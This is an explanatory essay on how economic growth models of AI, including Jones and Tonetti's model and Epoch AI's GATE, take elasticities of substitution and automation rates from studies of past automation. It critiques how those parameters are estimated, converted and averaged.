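# Substitution and automation parameters taken from past automation in AI growth models

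## What AI growth models take from past automation

Economists use growth models to study how artificial intelligence will affect incomes and work. These models are sets of equations that relate an economy's output to its workers, machines and knowledge. Most growth models of AI are task-based, which means they treat output as the result of many tasks, each performed by people or machines. Their results depend on two kinds of parameters. One measures how far plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. The other describes automation itself, such as the share of tasks machines already do and how fast they take over the rest. No one can yet observe these parameters in an economy that runs on advanced AI, so modellers take most of them from economic studies of earlier machines, from the combine harvester to the computer.

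### Output made from tasks

Task-based models are older than the interest in AI. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, credit Champernowne with the first, in 1961. Economists now build on the version from Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, who studied inventions that reduce the labour a job needs but increase the capital it needs (machines, buildings and other equipment). Firms adopt such an invention only if the machine costs less than the workers it replaces, so high wages encourage adoption. Zeira concluded that only countries with high productivity would adopt.

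Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, greatly simplified this model and applied it to AI. Before a task is automated, one unit of labour produces one unit of it, and afterwards one unit of capital does. For example, farm workers once threshed grain by hand, and a single combine harvester now does the work of dozens of them. The displaced workers move to tasks that people still do, so the same workforce concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks.

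The effect of automation on growth depends on how tasks combine. In the simplest version of Zeira's model, output is the product of all tasks, each raised to a fixed power. Output per person then grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), where g is the yearly improvement in general technology and α is the weight of the tasks that machines do. If g is 1 per cent, automation that raises α from a third to a half raises growth from 1.5 to 2 per cent a year, and raises capital owners' share of income from a third to a half. Two centuries of automation should therefore have made growth accelerate, but Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts American growth at a stable 2 per cent or so a year for 150 years. To explain this, the model needs a force that offsets automation, and Aghion and colleagues found one in the way tasks combine.

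### How tasks combine

They replaced the multiplication with a CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". Leaving out general technology, which multiplies the whole, the formula is:

Y = (∫ Y_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Y is total output and Y_i is the amount of task i that gets done. Tasks are labeled from 0 to 1, so an interval of length one third contains a third of all tasks. The formula raises the quantity of each task to the power ρ, adds up the results with the integral, and raises the total to the power 1/ρ.

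The exponent ρ, the substitution parameter, is related to the more familiar elasticity of substitution σ by ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. If one input becomes one per cent cheaper relative to another, σ is the percentage by which firms raise their use of it relative to the other. When the inputs are two different tasks, σ is the task elasticity, which is the value needed for the AI models.

If the relative price of a task falls by 10 per cent and σ is 0.5, firms use only about 5 per cent more of it, so its share of their spending falls. Tasks with σ below 1 (which makes ρ negative) are complements, meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. If σ is 1, firms use about 10 per cent more, the task's share of spending stays the same, and the formula becomes Zeira's multiplication again. Enough of one task can then offset any shortage of another. If σ is above 1, firms shift their spending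 towards whatever has become cheaper, and the economy could even do without some tasks.

When tasks are complements, a task that people still perform can limit total output. Economists call such a task a bottleneck or a weak link. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a growth model on seventy years of American data and gives the extreme case for a finite list of tasks. If a producer has unlimited amounts of every task except one, total output equals the quantity of that one.

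Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, works through a milder example in the documentation of its growth model, *GATE* (2025). It sets ρ at −0.5, which corresponds to σ = 2/3, and spreads labour evenly so that one unit of every task gets done. The sum inside the brackets is then 1, and so is output. If AI supplies unlimited labour on a third of the tasks, the sum falls to 2/3, because an enormous number raised to the power −0.5 is practically zero. Output therefore rises from 1 to (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25.

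Most of that gain comes early. Ten times as much labour on the favoured third multiplies output by 1.68, a hundred times as much multiplies it by 2.04, and any further increase adds at most about 0.1 to that multiple. With σ = 1, the same hundredfold increase would multiply output by 4.6, and with σ = 2 by 16, and neither case has a ceiling.

The figure of 2.25 also assumes that every worker stays in the same post. If all the workers AI displaces move to the remaining two thirds of the tasks, each of those tasks gets 50% more labour, and the figure rises to 3.375 with no change in σ. Epoch AI lets users of GATE choose between complete labour reallocation, which is the default, and none. It considers the first relatively aggressive and the second extremely conservative.

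The gain in output also depends on capital. Epoch AI's note on the example refers to total output, but GATE's CES function combines only the labour tasks, and the model then combines that total with physical capital to produce output. At the default settings labour has an exponent of 0.65, so multiplying the labour total by 2.25 at first raises output by a factor of 2.25^0.65, or about 1.7. Output reaches 2.25 times its original level only after the stock of buildings and equipment has grown in the same proportion.

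Complementarity also explains why automation need not speed up growth. As machines get better and more plentiful, the tasks they do become cheap and take a shrinking share of spending, while human tasks, where productivity grows slowly, take a growing share. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. Aghion and colleagues include this effect, which Zeira's model lacked. In their model, automation raises capital's share of income while cheaper machines lower it, and the two effects can roughly balance for a very long time.

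Computers seem to behave this way. Jones notes that a desktop machine today has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American private business income going to information technology fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently. This is fairly good evidence that σ is below 1, because an elasticity above 1 would have raised the share as prices fell, and the steady spread of computers to new tasks would also have raised it. The decline is much weaker evidence of how far below 1 σ is.

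The long record of steady growth would not settle even that much on its own, because Nakamura and Zeira match the same stable division of income between workers and owners with an elasticity above 1. In their model the economy keeps inventing new tasks for people, and firms find it worthwhile to adopt all of them only if σ is above 1. With ρ = −0.5, doubling the number of tasks while the workforce stays the same cuts output to an eighth, because the economy cannot do without any of the new tasks. With σ = 2, the same doubling of tasks doubles output. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge this difficulty and avoid it by keeping the list of tasks fixed and treating inventions as new procedures for old tasks (a tractor with satellite guidance is a new way to till the soil). Readers who doubt that the list of tasks is fixed therefore have some reason to doubt the low elasticity too.

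### Machine for person, and task for task

In these models, "substitution" can mean either a machine replacing a person within a task or more of one task making up for less of another. The task elasticity σ measures only the second.

Within a task, modellers commonly assume that substitution is perfect. Zeira (1995), in *Workers, Machines and Economic Growth*, an earlier working paper, already had machines that do the same job as the workers they replace. Jones and Tonetti write the amount of task i as

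Y_i = ψ_k K_i + ψ_ℓ L_i

where K_i and L_i are the capital and labour assigned to the task and each ψ is the productivity of one unit. Because the two terms simply add, a firm uses whichever is cheaper for the result and drops the other. A machine that works five times as fast as a person but costs ten times as much stays in the showroom; if its price falls by more than half, the whole task changes hands. In GATE the addition is between human workers and "digital workers". Epoch AI counts the latter by dividing the computing power assigned to a task by the computing power that an AI system needs to match one person at it.

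A person and a machine can be perfect substitutes at every task that both can do, while human work and machine work as a whole remain complements because they consist of different tasks. The introduction to *GATE* blurs this distinction by listing the strength of complementarity between AI and human inputs among the settings that users can change. In the model's equations, AI and people are interchangeable within any automated task, and this setting governs how tasks combine.

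The confusion matters because most evidence about AI concerns single tasks. In the slides for a talk with the same title as his essay, Jones uses the example of radiologists. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that we should stop training them, yet there are more radiologists now and their pay is higher. Jones attributes this to their job being a bundle of complementary tasks, of which reading scans is one. A system that reads scans as well as a doctor is a near-perfect substitute in that task, but we can infer little from this about the hospital's overall gain, and nothing about σ from even a high benchmark score.

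Most published studies of substitution estimate the capital–labour elasticity, which describes how easily machines replace workers across a whole economy. This measure combines two kinds of substitution, since cheaper machines lead firms both to use more machines in tasks already automated and to automate new tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat it as an upper limit on the task elasticity, σ. Other modellers have been less strict. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) reports that growth models of AI set σ between 0.5 and 0.67 based on capital–labour estimates.

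### The borrowed numbers

Besides the elasticity of substitution, AI growth models take three main parameters from past automation. The automated share β is the fraction of tasks that machines do. The automation rate x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The third parameter is the speed at which machines improve relative to people. If x stays at 2 per cent a year, the number of human tasks halves about every 35 years but never reaches zero.

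Aghion and colleagues show how the two families meet. When capital K spreads evenly over the automated tasks and labour L evenly over the rest, the CES function becomes

Y = (β^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1 − β)^(1−ρ) L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

again leaving general technology aside. The term with L is the human part of the economy, and with ρ negative it is the part that sets the limit. But if β reaches 1 the human term vanishes, output is simply K, and ρ drops out of the result. The elasticity matters for exactly as long as people still have some essential task to do.

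Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that criticises Jones's forecasts, attributes their slow growth almost entirely to the elasticity and little of it to the automation rate, about 2 per cent a year. (The post uses a σ of 0.2; the March 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper uses 0.3.) The blogger expects AI to be general enough that weak links will constrain growth less than Jones believes. This argument has some merit, but the formula suggests that the two families of parameters are harder to separate than the post implies. A low elasticity slows growth only while human tasks remain, and how long they remain depends on the automation rate.

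AI growth models differ in how much they take from past automation. Jones and Tonetti base both their substitution and automation parameters on it, and estimate among other things that machines have improved at the tasks they do at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. Epoch AI's GATE model takes its elasticity from a study of capital and labour in the aggregate economy, and its starting value for β, 10 per cent, partly from work on American labour markets between 1987 and 2017. It bases the speed of automation on estimates of how much computing power AI will need for each further task. Models also borrow values from one another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adopts GATE's elasticity of 0.61 as its baseline and applies it to the tasks that make up AI research, although the Epoch AI value came from data on the whole economy.

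AI growth models borrow parameters from past automation because no economy has been through the automation they describe, and the alternative is to guess. Aghion and colleagues see AI as the latest stage of a process that has gone on for at least 200 years, and count it an advantage of this view that history can "discipline our modeling of AI". Jones and Tonetti call their simulations inherently speculative but stress that they are based on measured automation. A model that reproduces the past seventy years has at least passed one test that an invented parameter has not, though the past may not be the right test. Epoch AI believes a key distinction between AI and earlier technologies is that AI can eventually automate every labour task people now perform, yet the elasticity it uses comes from economies in which no machine could do that.

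*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, an essay of March 2026, traces the disagreement between the two camps largely to weak links. AI researchers and company heads expect large effects on growth within decades or even years, while the essay quotes Jones and Tonetti's work as putting output only 4 per cent higher by 2040. Small changes in a borrowed number can produce gaps of that kind. If σ is 0.3, unlimited labour on a third of the tasks raises output by 19 per cent. If σ is two thirds, the value in Epoch AI's example, the gain is 125 per cent, and if σ is 1 there is no ceiling. It therefore matters whether values estimated from past automation also hold for AI, and how much of what the models conclude about bottlenecks would still hold if they do not.

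## Choosing an elasticity of substitution from economic studies

Economists have published thousands of estimates of the capital–labour elasticity since about 1960, and AI modellers draw on these even though their models need the task elasticity. Epoch AI based GATE's σ on a review of US studies. Jones and Tonetti cite three newer sources, with estimates from 0.3 to 0.7. In the earlier example of unlimited labour on a third of all tasks, output rises by 19 per cent if σ is 0.3 and by 158 per cent if it is 0.7.

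### How economists estimate it

For capital and labour, σ measures how much more capital per worker firms use when wages rise relative to the rental price of capital, the yearly cost of using a machine. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021), a review of 121 studies, traces the concept to the early 1930s. Economists could not estimate it until Robert Solow introduced the CES function in 1956.

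Prices rarely change alone, though. Technology changes at the same time, and it also affects how much capital firms use. If an economy combines capital K and labour L with a CES function, and firms keep their costs as low as they can, the capital they use per unit of labour follows

log(K/L) = constant + σ log(w/r) + (σ − 1) log(A_K/A_L)

Here w is the wage, r is the rental price, and A_K and A_L are the productivities of a unit of capital and a unit of labour. Researchers can find or construct figures for K, L, w and r, but nobody observes A_K or A_L.

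In the American private sector, capital per unit of labour grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1987 and 2021, and wages grew 0.9 per cent a year faster than the rental price of capital (Young 2025, *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*). If A_K/A_L stayed the same, σ would be 1.7/0.9, or about 1.9. But a σ of 0.5 fits the same figures if capital became 2.5 per cent less productive each year relative to labour. Sato (1977) and Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) showed that data on quantities and prices alone cannot determine which value is right. Every estimate of σ therefore also depends on an assumption, usually about technology.

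Young calculates that σ would have to exceed 1.38 for the productivity of both capital and labour to have grown since 1987, and 1.72 for both to have grown since 2004. Few published estimates are that high, and lower values imply that capital became less productive even as computers kept improving. For both to have grown with a σ of 0.5, total productivity would have had to grow by 1.2 per cent a year after 2004, almost four times the measured rate. Young finds it implausible that official statistics missed that much growth.

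The task-based model can explain this puzzle. When machines take over more tasks, the existing capital is spread across more of them, and if tasks are complements, this looks like falling productivity of capital in the aggregate figures. I find this explanation persuasive, but it means that a low σ comes with falling measured productivity of capital, so anyone who rejects that fall has to accept that machines and workers are substitutes.

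 The three main sources that Jones and Tonetti cite, and the one behind GATE, handle the problem in different ways.

### The main estimates

Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, collected 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They ran a meta-regression, which treats each published estimate as one observation and tests which features of a study explain its result. Most of the spread came from how researchers had modelled technical change, as the equation above suggests. The average estimate for the whole economy was 0.54, according to Young. Knoblach and coauthors then corrected for techniques that give biased answers in simulations and arrived at a long-run value between 0.45 and 0.87. They rejected a σ of 1 throughout. Most of the estimates for single industries did not differ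 significantly from the one for the whole economy.

Gechert and colleagues used a broader set of 3,186 estimates, including comparisons between countries. The average is 0.9 when each study counts equally, close to the σ of 1 that many models assume for convenience. But publication bias, the tendency to report some results more than others, inflates this average. An estimate of 0.3 is statistically significant if its standard error is 0.1, but with a standard error of 0.4, an estimate must be about 0.8 or more to be significant. If researchers tend to drop insignificant results, the imprecise studies that get published will show large elasticities. Gechert and colleagues found this pattern, and correcting for it lowered the average to 0.5.

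They got from 0.5 to 0.3 by giving more weight to studies with better methods. They recorded 71 features of each estimate and calculated what a study with the best features would find. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the result extends up to 0.6. They admit that "best practice" is subjective, but say that to reach 0.3 it is enough to prefer studies that compare industries rather than countries and that use the condition linking the amount of capital to its rental price. Many studies use only the matching condition for labour and wages.

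The preference for the capital condition is open to question. Wages appear on payrolls, but firms own much of their capital, so researchers often have to estimate a rental price from interest rates, depreciation and the price of new equipment. Random errors in a price make firms look less responsive to it than they are, which biases the estimate of σ towards zero. Measurement error could therefore explain some of the gap between 0.5 and 0.3. The two reviews also disagree about what causes the spread, as Gechert and colleagues found that assumptions about technical change had little systematic effect.

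*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) avoids assumptions about how technology evolves by comparing American factories at a single point in time. This approach needs an elasticity for the individual plant, which *The micro elasticity of substitution and non-neutral technology* (Raval, 2019) estimates from differences in local wages. If factories in high-wage towns use more capital per worker than similar factories in low-wage towns, the size of the difference gives σ. Local wages may also reflect the technology of local factories, so Raval checked the results with instruments, which are variables that should affect a plant's wages without affecting its technology. The plant-level estimates in the 2021 paper use the Census of Manufactures from 1987 to 2007, excluding plants that opened in the census year.

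The elasticity for manufacturing as a whole is higher than the plant-level elasticity if customers respond strongly to prices. When wages rise, costs rise most at plants that use a lot of labour, and some of their customers switch to plants that use more machines. Manufacturing then uses more capital per worker even if no plant has changed its methods. Raval and Oberfield show, in an earlier version of the paper, that the aggregate elasticity is a weighted average of the plant-level elasticity and the elasticity of demand (the percentage of sales a plant loses when it raises its price by one per cent). The weight on demand depends on how much plants differ in their use of capital. With invented values of 0.4 for the plant-level elasticity, 3 for the demand elasticity and 0.1 for the weight on demand, the aggregate elasticity is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.66.

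The published estimate is between 0.5 and 0.7, with a slight decline since 1970. A working paper with the same title (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) reported about 0.7, stable since 1970, and substantially higher values for less-developed countries. The two versions are close, but modellers should say which one they cite. The method is probably the most convincing of the four on technology, but it covers only manufacturing, and most of the work that AI might take over is in other sectors.

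Young's own estimate comes from 61 American private industries between 1987 and 2021. He works with yearly growth rates and lets the productivities of capital, labour and intermediate inputs (what firms buy from other firms) trade off against each other over time. To separate σ from technology, he assumes that the yearly shocks to these productivities are unrelated, which he calls a "heroic" assumption. His main conclusions hardly change when he relaxes it around his estimates, though he notes that this test cannot prove the assumption right. In the best-fitting versions of his model, σ is around a half. Jones and Tonetti report his result as 0.4 to 0.5.

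| Source | Data | How it separates σ from technology | σ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knoblach and colleagues | 2,419 US estimates, published 1961–2017 | Adjusts for the method of each study | 0.45 to 0.87 | −1.22 to −0.15 |
| Gechert and colleagues | 3,186 estimates from 121 studies | Adjusts for method and publication bias | 0.3 | −2.33 |
| Oberfield and Raval | US manufacturing plants | Compares plants at one point in time | 0.5 to 0.7 | −1 to −0.43 |
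| Young | 61 US industries, 1987–2021 | Assumes unrelated productivity shocks | about 0.5 | about −1 |

All four studies put σ below 1, but they agree much less on how far below, and none tested it over price changes nearly as large as those AI modellers have in mind. Over the 34 years of Young's data, wages rose by only about 36 per cent relative to the rental price of capital. A model in which AI multiplies the labour on some tasks a hundredfold applies the same σ far outside that range.

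The elasticity may not be constant over time. *Endogenous Sigma-Augmenting Technological Change* (Kemnitz and Knoblach, 2020) added the middle year of each study's data to an earlier meta-regression and found that estimates rose by 0.003 to 0.005 per year, or 0.15 to 0.24 over half a century. The trend could reflect changes in method that the regression does not capture, and it conflicts with the slight decline that Oberfield and Raval found in manufacturing. *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?* (Knoblach and Stöckl, 2019), a literature review, concludes that the elasticity economists usually estimate depends on technology and institutions, so it is not a fixed property of production.

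### From machines and workers to tasks

Jones and Tonetti prove that when the set of automated tasks is fixed, the whole economy behaves like a CES function of capital and labour, whose elasticity of substitution equals the elasticity between tasks, σ. Capital does the automated tasks and labour does the others, so using more capital per worker just means doing more of the automated tasks relative to the human ones.

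The list of automated tasks changes when prices do. If wages rise, machines become cheaper than people for some tasks, and firms automate them. Capital per worker then rises by more than σ alone would imply, so Jones and Tonetti treat the capital–labour elasticity as an upper limit on σ.

The formula that Aghion and colleagues derived, in which machines do a share β of the tasks, shows how big the gap can be. Cost-minimising firms in that economy choose

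K/L = (β/(1 − β)) × (w/r)^σ

Suppose the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.3 and the share of tasks done by machines, β, is 40 per cent. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the rental price of capital and β stays the same, capital per worker rises by about 2.9 per cent. If β also rises to 40.5 per cent, capital per worker rises by about 5.1 per cent. An economist who saw only prices and quantities would attribute the whole increase to substitution and estimate σ at about 0.5.

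Jones and Tonetti use this argument to justify their baseline σ of 0.3, and they check how their results change with other values. They also point to the falling share of income that goes to computers. But the argument gives only an upper bound on σ. If the correct capital–labour elasticity is 0.3, as Gechert and colleagues estimate, σ should be lower than 0.3. If it is 0.6, the middle of Oberfield and Raval's range, a σ of 0.3 requires automation to account for half of the measured response to prices. It may well do so, but none of these studies measured automation's share of the response.

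The ceiling also applies only to estimates that include the automation response. Oberfield and Raval's probably do, since factories in high-wage places have had time to automate more. Young's may not, because his estimate of σ holds A_K and A_L fixed, and in his account tasks that pass from workers to machines show up as changes in those two terms. If his method works as intended, his estimate of 0.5 is close to the task elasticity itself, and 0.3 is too low. Unlimited labour on a third of tasks would then raise output by 50 per cent instead of 19.

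By contrast, the value in GATE is probably too high if Jones and Tonetti are right. Epoch AI took Knoblach and colleagues' range for the long-run elasticity between capital and labour and used it directly as the elasticity between tasks, which they did not estimate. Long-run estimates also give firms the most time to automate. In addition, GATE's fixed exponents on labour and physical capital set the elasticity between those two inputs to 1, a value that Knoblach and colleagues rejected.

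Estimates of how kinds of work substitute for each other would be a better starting point. Many economists have studied substitution between skilled and unskilled workers, who mostly do different tasks. Havranek and Irsova's meta-analysis of these estimates found that researchers underreport insignificant results and that the published elasticities are substantially exaggerated. Most researchers estimate the inverse, 1/σ, from how relative wages respond to relative numbers of workers. Measurement error biases 1/σ towards zero and therefore biases σ upwards. When researchers instead regress quantities on rental prices, errors in the prices bias σ downwards.

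Technology complicates estimates of the elasticity between workers with different schooling, just as it does estimates for capital. Young cites Bils, Kaymak and Wu, who find that this elasticity must be above 4 if no schooling group ever became less productive in absolute terms. They say a value that high would require economists to radically revise their beliefs.

Estimates of substitution between occupations are closer still to the elasticity used in AI growth models. Examples include Humlum's work on robots in Denmark and the work of Goos, Manning and Salomons, but neither Jones and Tonetti nor Epoch AI bases σ on such work. An occupation is still a bundle of tasks, and people can change which tasks they do without changing their job title. An elasticity between radiologists and nurses would include some of that reshuffling, so it would not be a pure task elasticity either.

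### Converting σ into ρ

Economists usually publish σ, while the code of a growth model often uses ρ, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Converting a single number is simple, but a modeller who starts from a range has to decide whether to average before or after converting.

In the appendix to *GATE*, Epoch AI converts both ends of Knoblach and colleagues' range from σ to ρ and averages the results. A σ of 0.45 gives a ρ of −1.22, and a σ of 0.87 gives −0.15. Their average is −0.69, but the paper reports −0.65, which is also the model's default. The error matters little, since −0.65 corresponds to a σ of 0.61 and −0.69 to one of 0.59.

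The order of the steps matters more. Averaging 0.45 and 0.87 first gives a σ of 0.66, which converts to a ρ of about −0.52. Converting each value before averaging gives a lower ρ, because ρ changes much faster when σ is low, so the low end of the range counts for more. Averaging ρ is equivalent to taking the harmonic mean of σ, which is always below the ordinary average.

If labour on a third of the tasks is unlimited, output in the model can grow by a factor of at most 1.5^(σ/(1 − σ)). This ceiling is 1.87 for the default ρ of −0.65, 1.81 for −0.69 and 2.20 for −0.52. The mean American estimate of σ, 0.54, converts to a ρ of −0.85 and would give a ceiling of 1.61.

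No method of averaging is correct in general, because there is no special reason to think the midpoint of a range is the true value. The ends of Knoblach and colleagues' range give ceilings of 1.39 and about 15, and no single number can represent both. A modeller who wants one default could reasonably choose any of the values above, as long as they document the original range and the order of the steps.

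Epoch AI lets users of GATE set ρ anywhere from −5 to −0.2, which means a σ between 0.17 and 0.83. The upper limit keeps tasks complements but leaves out the top of the range that the default came from. The lower limit is well below every estimate in the table. Some of these limits exist because the program that solves the model can become unstable at extreme values. Tasks become nearly perfect complements only when ρ is very far below zero. The documentation warns that this also happens when ρ is very close to zero, but σ then approaches 1, where there is no ceiling on output.

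A worse mistake is to read a published σ as if it were ρ. In an online discussion about whether AI could speed up its own development, one participant gave 0.45 to 0.87 as a range for ρ, and another had to explain that it was for σ. Read as ρ, those values imply a σ of 1.8 to 7.7, so tasks that are complements under the study's estimates become strong substitutes. Bottlenecks disappear from the model, and unlimited labour on a third of tasks produces unlimited output.

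The sign of ρ reveals this error, because any σ below 1 gives a negative ρ. GATE accepts only negative values, so a user could not enter 0.45. But some economists write the CES function with −ρ in the exponent, and then σ = 1/(1 + ρ) and a positive ρ means complements. Under that convention, a ρ of 0.65 is equivalent to GATE's −0.65. It is safest to copy the formula along with the number.

### What to record about an estimate

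A modeller should record which two inputs the elasticity compares, since σ can refer to capital and labour, skilled and unskilled workers, or two tasks. They should also note whether firms could automate new tasks during the period studied. If so, the estimate is an upper bound on the task elasticity, and a model that uses it unchanged will understate bottlenecks.

The record should also include the place, the years, the size of the price changes and the assumption used to separate σ from technology. For a figure from a meta-analysis, it should say whether the number is the raw average or a corrected one, because a modeler could take 0.9, 0.5 or 0.3 from Gechert and colleagues' paper alone. It also helps to note the version of the source, since Oberfield and Raval's range changed between drafts and Jones and Tonetti mark their paper as preliminary.

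GATE's entry would state roughly that its σ range of 0.45 to 0.87 comes from studies of long-run substitution between capital and labour in the United States, published from 1961 to 2017. It would add that converting each end to ρ and averaging gives −0.69, but that the model uses −0.65 and applies it between labour tasks. Someone checking the model could then see that the estimates are for different inputs from those in the model and that the arithmetic is slightly off.

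Modellers can also test the elasticity once it is in the code. Raising labour on a third of the tasks from one unit to a very large value, while keeping the rest at one unit each, should multiply the task total by almost exactly 1.5^(σ/(1 − σ)). If σ is meant to be 0.61 and the multiplier is far above 1.9, someone has probably entered σ where the program expects ρ.

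## Setting the share of tasks automated and the speed of automation

Besides an elasticity of substitution, a growth model of AI needs values for the share of tasks already automated and for how quickly machines take over the rest. Statistical offices count workers, wages and machines but not tasks, so modellers have to infer the automated share, β. Epoch AI starts GATE with 10 per cent of tasks automated, which looks irreconcilable with Jones and Tonetti's figure of 81 per cent for American private business in 2023.

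### GATE's starting value

In *GATE*, Epoch AI describes the starting β as a latent variable that loosely corresponds to the fraction of tasks automated when the simulation begins in 2025. If it were zero, AI could do no useful work at the start, however many chips it ran on, so computing power would have no economic value. The default is 10 per cent, and users can choose any value from 5 to 20 per cent.

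Epoch AI gives two reasons for the default. One is that computing's share of world output rose from nothing to about 0.1 per cent by the 2000s, which implies an automated share of 10 per cent under GATE's production function and its estimates of the computing power needed to replace a worker. The formula that Aghion and colleagues derived shows roughly how this works. If D is the number of digital workers and L the number of people, then

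spending on digital workers / spending on people = (β/(1 − β))^(1−ρ) × (D/L)^ρ

In GATE, labour tasks receive 65 per cent of output, so 0.1 per cent of output is about 0.15 per cent of spending on those tasks. With GATE's ρ of −0.65, a β of 10 per cent matches that 0.15 per cent if there are about 80 digital workers for every person. Digital workers can be this numerous and earn so little because tasks are complements.

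The result depends heavily on the number of digital workers. If each needed only a tenth of the computing power, there would be ten times as many, and the same spending would imply a β of about 22 per cent. If each needed ten times as much, β would be about 4 per cent. GATE allows the computing power per worker on the easiest tasks to be 100 times higher or lower than its default. (These figures treat all automated tasks as equally demanding, while in GATE the harder ones need more computing power.)

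The spending figure is uncertain too. A footnote to the 0.1 per cent figure cites chip revenues of about 0.4 per cent of world output in 2005. Both figures could be right, since many chips go into televisions and cars, but Epoch AI does not explain the difference. Using 0.4 per cent in the formula above raises β to about 20 per cent, the top of the permitted range. The evidence therefore supports a range like Epoch AI's better than it supports 10 per cent in particular.

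### Acemoglu and Restrepo's task content

Epoch AI's other reason is a result from *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), which studied why American demand for labour has grown so slowly in recent decades. According to GATE, the paper found a net change of about 10 per cent in the "task content of production" between 1987 and 2017.

The task content, Γ, is the share of tasks that people do relative to machines, adjusted for how productive each is at them. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, machines do the tasks below a certain point on a line and people do those above it. Automation moves that point up and lowers Γ. New tasks that people do better than machines extend the line at the upper end and raise Γ, while the oldest tasks drop off the other end. The share of income that goes to workers is then

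s_L = 1 / (1 + ((1 − Γ)/Γ) × ((r/A_K)/(w/A_L))^(1−σ))

where the last bracket compares the cost of getting work done by machine, r/A_K, with the cost of getting it done by a person, w/A_L. If σ is below 1 and machines become relatively cheaper, the workers' share rises. Automation always lowers it, whatever σ is.

This difference lets Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate changes in task content, which nobody records. For each industry, they take the change in workers' share of income, subtract the part that changing prices can explain, and treat the remainder as a change in task content. For example, if workers' share falls from 65 to 60 per cent when cheaper machines alone would have raised it to 66, the method attributes a fall of six points to task content. They then divide such changes into displacement, where machines take over tasks, and reinstatement, where new tasks bring people back. They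 check the results against separate measures of automation and new tasks in each industry.

The estimate depends on σ and on how fast machines are assumed to have improved. If σ is below 1 and machines improved faster than assumed, that improvement alone would have raised workers' share of income by more than the calculation allows for, so there must have been more automation to offset it.

The 10 per cent has larger problems as evidence for GATE's starting value. It is a change over thirty years, but the starting value is a level. It is also a net figure, so if new tasks offset part of the automation, machines took over more than 10 per cent. It covers industrial robots and all other machines in American industry, whereas GATE's starting share covers the tasks that computing power can do in the world economy. It is probably something of a coincidence that both of Epoch AI's methods give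 10 per cent.

### Counting automated tasks with a language model

Jones and Tonetti measured β more directly. They considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each sector, but decided that keeping the assistants' judgements consistent would take too much work. Instead they used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool in which a language model searches for sources and writes a report.

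The model first listed essential tasks for each sector, 150 according to the paper's description but 100 in the instructions it prints for motor vehicles. Each task had to be one that people could do, at least in principle, and had to exist both in 1950 and today. The instructions also asked for tasks that machines have since taken over completely, such as painting car bodies. The model then judged how far each task was automated at ten-year intervals, using a percentage for partial automation. It was told to rely on reputable empirical sources about the sector and to ignore economists' models of growth. β is the simple average across tasks. Equal weights are correct because the growth model's productivity terms already reflect each task's importance.

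For private business as a whole, Jones and Tonetti use these values to calibrate their growth model. The automation rates in the last column follow from the values of β.

| Year | Automated share β | Tasks left to people | Capital's share of income | Automation rate x since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 67% | 35% | |
| 1975 | 55% | 45% | 33% | 1.6% a year |
| 2000 | 72% | 28% | 33% | 1.9% a year |
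| 2023 | 81% | 19% | 42% | 1.7% a year |

Over the whole period x averaged about 1.7 per cent a year. The rate was far steadier than the rise in β, which slowed from 22 points in the first 25 years to 9 points in the last 23 because fewer human tasks were left to automate. Among other sectors, x averaged 1.6 per cent a year in retail trade, 2.0 in farming, 3.2 in software and 4.2 in computers.

A β of 81 per cent is consistent with workers still receiving 58 per cent of income if automated tasks have become cheap. In 1950 machines did a third of the tasks and accounted for about a third of income, so the average automated task cost about as much as the average human one. By the same calculation, the average human task cost about six times as much as the average automated one in 2023.

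The estimate of x for recent years is more sensitive to errors in β than the table suggests. Because x measures automation relative to the tasks that remain, small errors in β matter more as β approaches 100 per cent. If the true β in 2023 were 85 per cent, x since 2000 would be 2.7 per cent a year, and if it were 77 per cent, x would be 0.9 per cent. The same errors would move the average since 1950 only to 2.1 or 1.5 per cent. The long average is therefore a better choice for a modeller who wants a rate for the near future, even though the latest period seems more relevant.

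The instructions may also push β upwards because they are limited to tasks that machines have taken over completely and that existed in 1950, which removes most of the work that computers created for people. The definition of "automated" is also unclear. The instructions define it as nobody being involved, but a farmer still sits in many of the tractors that till the soil. The printed instructions for motor vehicles refer to the fraction of *farms* that have automated each task, presumably a leftover from the version for agriculture. This mistake may not have affected the results, but it shows that the procedure is still a draft.

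In their January slides for *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the automation rate their "one heroic measurement" and mention using Google's Gemini as a second opinion. They plan to repeat the queries many times to obtain standard errors. These would measure how consistent the answers are, but if a language model made the same mistake each time, the standard error would be small and β would still be wrong.

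### Why 10 and 81 per cent do not conflict

GATE measures the automated share of a different list of tasks than Jones and Tonetti do. Jones and Tonetti start from the work done in 1950 and ask how much of it any machine now does, so a combine harvester counts as automation. GATE's list contains only labour tasks, and harvesters belong to its separate stock of physical capital. GATE's starting β is the fraction of labour tasks that digital workers can already do.

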